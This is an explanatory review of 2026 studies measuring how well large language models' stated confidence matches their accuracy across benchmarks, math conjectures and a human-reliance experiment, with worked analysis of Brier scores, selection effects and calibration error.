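*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. For multiple-choice questions, they asked the models to reason step by step and give a probability for every option. Across all six sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

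The gap varied with the test. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It doesn't require any special bias, because a model that writes 80% beside every answer is overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. The nine-point average therefore depends on the mix of tests as well as on the models, and a study with more easy questions could have found underconfidence.

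Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of a question, because a logic puzzle and a trivia question differ in many other ways. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. The models stated 34.2% on average for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, where it was 92.0%.

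The researchers also measured how much overconfidence grew as the best achievable probability fell. A slope of 1 means that a model's confidence stays the same however hard the question is, and a slope of 0 means that it falls as much as the best achievable probability does. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 had one of 0.053. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six others 0.73, in line with the benefit of reasoning found in other experiments. The reasoning models' average stated confidence was 53.5%, very close to the true figure of 54.2%.

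LifeEval is a favourable case, though, because the prompt shows how hard each question is. Guessing within one year is clearly harder than guessing within twenty, whereas a hard trivia question may look just like an easy one. The researchers also changed LifeEval's scoring rule after registering their plan and dropped every question for which any model gave an unusable reply, which left only 86 of the 230 logic questions.

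### A test built around confidence

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. A quarter of the questions were about physical scenes, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest asked for facts meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models had to give one answer from A to D and the probability that it was right, with 25 defined in the prompt as a random guess.

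Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing at random and always writing 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, which sounds damning but needn't mean poor calibration. A model that gets a share a of its answers right and always states exactly a has a Brier score of

$$a(1-a)$$

The model in the earlier example, which was right 70% of the time and always wrote 70%, scores 0.21, which is worse than the random guesser's score. This makes the Brier score hard to use for comparing the calibration of models with different accuracy. Flash-Lite's score does show poor calibration, because it would have done better, with a score of 0.25, by writing 50% beside every answer.

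The same formula helps compare models with people. One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, practically equal to those of the best models. But the volunteer got only 70.5% of the answers right, and stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, and stating that number every time would have scored 0.143. The volunteer's stated confidence therefore scored 0.103 better than a constant number would have, and Gemini's scored 0.040 better. On this test, one person was better than a leading model at knowing which answers to doubt, though a second volunteer might have done much better or worse.

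On the unknowable questions, models mostly wrote 25% but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. The questions may have been easier to guess than intended, perhaps because some kiosk colours are more common than others. The models may also have written 25% because the prompt gave that number for a guess.

Refusals make the ranking of companies less certain. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often declined to quote from books, mostly on copyright grounds. The researchers replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. This scores better than a confident mistake but worse than a confident correct answer, so a model's score partly reflects its policy on quotation.

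### Good and bad results for the same models

Two other studies tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits, 66 of them photographs and 132 made by image generators. After seeing four labelled examples, each model judged one portrait at a time, giving an answer of "real" or "AI", a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

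In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models the work of a junior financial analyst, searching a folder of invented company documents and combining facts from several of them. A typical task was checking whether a fund could buy more of an investment under the rules in force on a given date. Each model answered 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. For each run, it returned an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had relied on. In a separate quiz, the models read values from pictures of charts and tables.

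The table gives average stated confidence first and accuracy second, in percent. For the portraits, accuracy counts photographs and AI images equally.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz (102 answers) | 97.9 / 97.1 | 89.3 / 97.1 |
| Portraits (198 answers) | 92.9 / 92.8 | 82.9 / 88.6 |
| Relevant documents only (123 answers) | 98.5 / 82.9 | 91.8 / 89.4 |
| Full folder (about 120 answers) | 97.7 / 78.9 | 88.2 / 80.5 |

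Judging either model's calibration from a single row would be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence stayed between 93% and 98.5% while its accuracy ranged from 79% to 97%, so it looks well calibrated in the first two rows and badly overconfident in the last two. It was also more confident about the documents than about the portraits, although it got fewer of the document questions right. Fable 5 was underconfident by six to eight points on the easier tests and closest to calibrated when it had only the relevant documents.

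Even Sol's excellent result on the portraits holds only on average. Its accuracy on each type of image implies that 115 of its 116 "AI" verdicts were right, but only 65 of its 82 "real" verdicts (79%). Its confidence was only 8.5 points lower on wrong answers than on right ones, or roughly 85% against 94%. A user checking a profile picture would have good reason to trust an "AI" verdict and much less reason to trust a "real" one, even if Sol stated similar confidence in both.

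Still, the portrait results suggest progress. Several of the 14 models that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2026 were more than 20 points overconfident. The worst was Llama 4 Maverick, with 87.5% confidence and 58.3% accuracy. All five models added in July had confidence within six points of their accuracy. But their accuracy depended on the examples in the prompt. With a different set of four examples, Sol's accuracy fell to 84.5%. If its confidence stayed near 93%, it would have been about eight points overconfident on nearly the same images.

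Marking errors exaggerate Sol's overconfidence on the document questions, but probably don't explain all of it. The grading program sometimes rejected correct answers, for example when a model wrote a date or an amount in an unexpected form. When Sol was given only the relevant documents, the program marked 21 of its 123 answers wrong, while a calibrated model with an average confidence of 98.5% should make about two errors. For Sol to be calibrated, about 19 of the 21 would have to be marking mistakes. Two of the 41 questions were faulty, which could account for six. A more lenient program changed 46 answers from wrong to right across all six models and both conditions, or about four for each model in each condition. So some overconfidence probably remains, but 41 questions are too few to say how much.

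### A hundred open conjectures

The largest gap between stated confidence and actual results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026, then worked on them until 1 September with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded eight problems that someone had already solved and five that had no clear or faithful statement. The model solved nine of the other 87, with proofs checked by the program Lean.

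| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate 0.103. At its stated probabilities, the model would have been expected to solve about 54 problems. Its Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often replaced a problem with one that looked easier and mistook this plausible reduction for a proof. It reduced the conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

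The model chose these problems because it had rated them highly, and choosing this way favors problems whose chances it overestimated. It can therefore be overconfident on the chosen problems even if its estimates are right on average across all the problems it considered. Suppose it considers 1,000 conjectures and has a 10% chance of solving each. It estimates 62% for 100 of them and about 4% for the other 900, which averages about 10%. If it keeps only the first 100, it will state 62% and solve about 10%, almost exactly the published result.

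Discarding the problems on which a model reports low confidence can make existing miscalibration look worse, but it can't make a model look miscalibrated if it is calibrated at every level of confidence. Such a model solves 60% of the problems it rates at 60%, and discarding the problems it rates below 50% doesn't change that.

How much it adds depends on how closely success follows the stated probability. Suppose the success rate rises in a straight line with slope β as the stated probability rises. The gap among the chosen problems is then

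$$\text{gap}_{\text{chosen}} = \text{gap}_{\text{all}} + (1-\beta)\,(\bar{p}_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{p}_{\text{all}})$$

where each p̄ is an average stated probability and "all" refers to every problem the model considered. The last term is the part due to selection. It disappears if β is 1, and it is largest if the stated probability has nothing to do with success.

A straight line fitted to the 87 results has a slope of about 0.73. The average rating of all candidates can't be below 0, so selection would account for at most 0.27 × 0.617, or 0.17, of the 0.51 gap. If that average were 0.30, selection would account for 0.09. But the slope is very uncertain because it is based on only nine successes. If the true slope were only 0.1, selection could in principle explain the whole gap.

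If selection explained the whole gap, the model's estimates would be right on average across all the candidates, and it would have solved 45 more of the rejected problems than it predicted. The model solved about 5% of the chosen problems that it rated lowest. At that rate, it would have had to reject more than 900 candidates to make up the 45, even if it had rated them all at 0%. The paper doesn't report how many candidates the model considered, but selection probably explains only a minor part of the gap.

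The request may have inflated the numbers in a simpler way. A model that has to supply 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success can reach that number by writing 50% for problems it would otherwise rate lower, and many of the stated probabilities are exactly 50%. It is also unclear how much time the model's predictions assumed, because the paper mentions success within one or two focused sessions, while the original list allowed several weeks.

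The order of the numbers was more useful than their level. AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done better to start with the highest-rated ones. This evidence is also thin, because five of the nine solved problems belong to two groups of closely related conjectures, and the researchers did not control how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on those it rated highly, that could explain some of the difference in success.

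### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which the company built with the Center for AI Safety, is one of the few large benchmarks with a published calibration score. Models answer 2,500 very hard questions and state their confidence in each answer. The score is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

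$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026. The last column adds the error each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Calibration error | Error if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
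| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

Gemini's error is far lower than Nova Pro's, mostly because of a difference in accuracy, but it is closer to what a model would get by always claiming certainty. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did better than always claiming certainty, by 18 and 17 points.

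Comparing models with similar accuracy largely avoids this problem. In Scale AI's results from August 2025, one model had 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72, and another had 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34. The questions were about equally hard for both, so the second model was much better calibrated on these questions.

The choice of questions also makes every model look worse than it would in ordinary use. A question could enter the exam only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers ten questions at 80% confidence and gets eight right. An exam that keeps only the two it got wrong would show 80% confidence and no correct answers. So this selection, unlike the selection of conjectures, can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. The effect is strongest for the models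 used as filters and weaker for newer models that no longer make the same mistakes, which may explain part of the fall in calibration errors since the exam began.

Errors in the official answers to *Humanity's Last Exam* may make models look more overconfident than they are. According to an earlier version of the exam's Wikipedia article, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

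The same article gives calibration errors in February 2026 of 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46 for Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench. The scores use different formulas, but the contrast comes mainly from the questions. ConfidenceBench included many questions that the models could answer and others where they could recognise that they were guessing, while the exam consists of questions chosen to be too hard for them.

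None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists an accuracy of 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on a version of the exam called Diamond, but doesn't report a calibration error. Any calibration errors published later may not be comparable with the older ones. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety updated its revised version of the exam in September 2026 and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If a model's confidence doesn't adjust fully to difficulty, its calibration error would be higher on the new version even though the model hadn't changed.

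### What people do with the number

Better confidence numbers help only if people use them well. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with yes-or-no reasoning questions in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. Without help, participants were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%, so they were slightly overconfident. In a second experiment, participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, some saw the answer and the model's confidence in it, and a control group saw neither.

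Seeing a model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. On average, adding the model's confidence made people surer but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

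The effect was largest among people whose confidence in their first answer was below the median. Their overconfidence grew by 7.0 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 14.1 points when they also saw its stated confidence. Their accuracy also improved, by 8.6 and 11.9 points respectively. People who had been confident from the start hardly changed.

Participants seem to have taken the models' stated confidence as accurate, but it was too high. When GPT-4o and o1 stated 100%, they were right roughly 80% to 86% of the time. A 10-point drop in their confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, which implies that they were right only about 55% to 61% of the time when they stated 90%. Answers that the models gave with 80% to 90% confidence made participants more overconfident but not more accurate.

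A model's confidence could still, in principle, be useful to people. Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the questions that people were unsure about and those that the models were unsure about, so the models' numbers contained information that people lacked. Their experiment showed participants only the models' own numbers. Testing whether people can use that information would require showing some participants a corrected number, such as 60% where the model wrote 90%.
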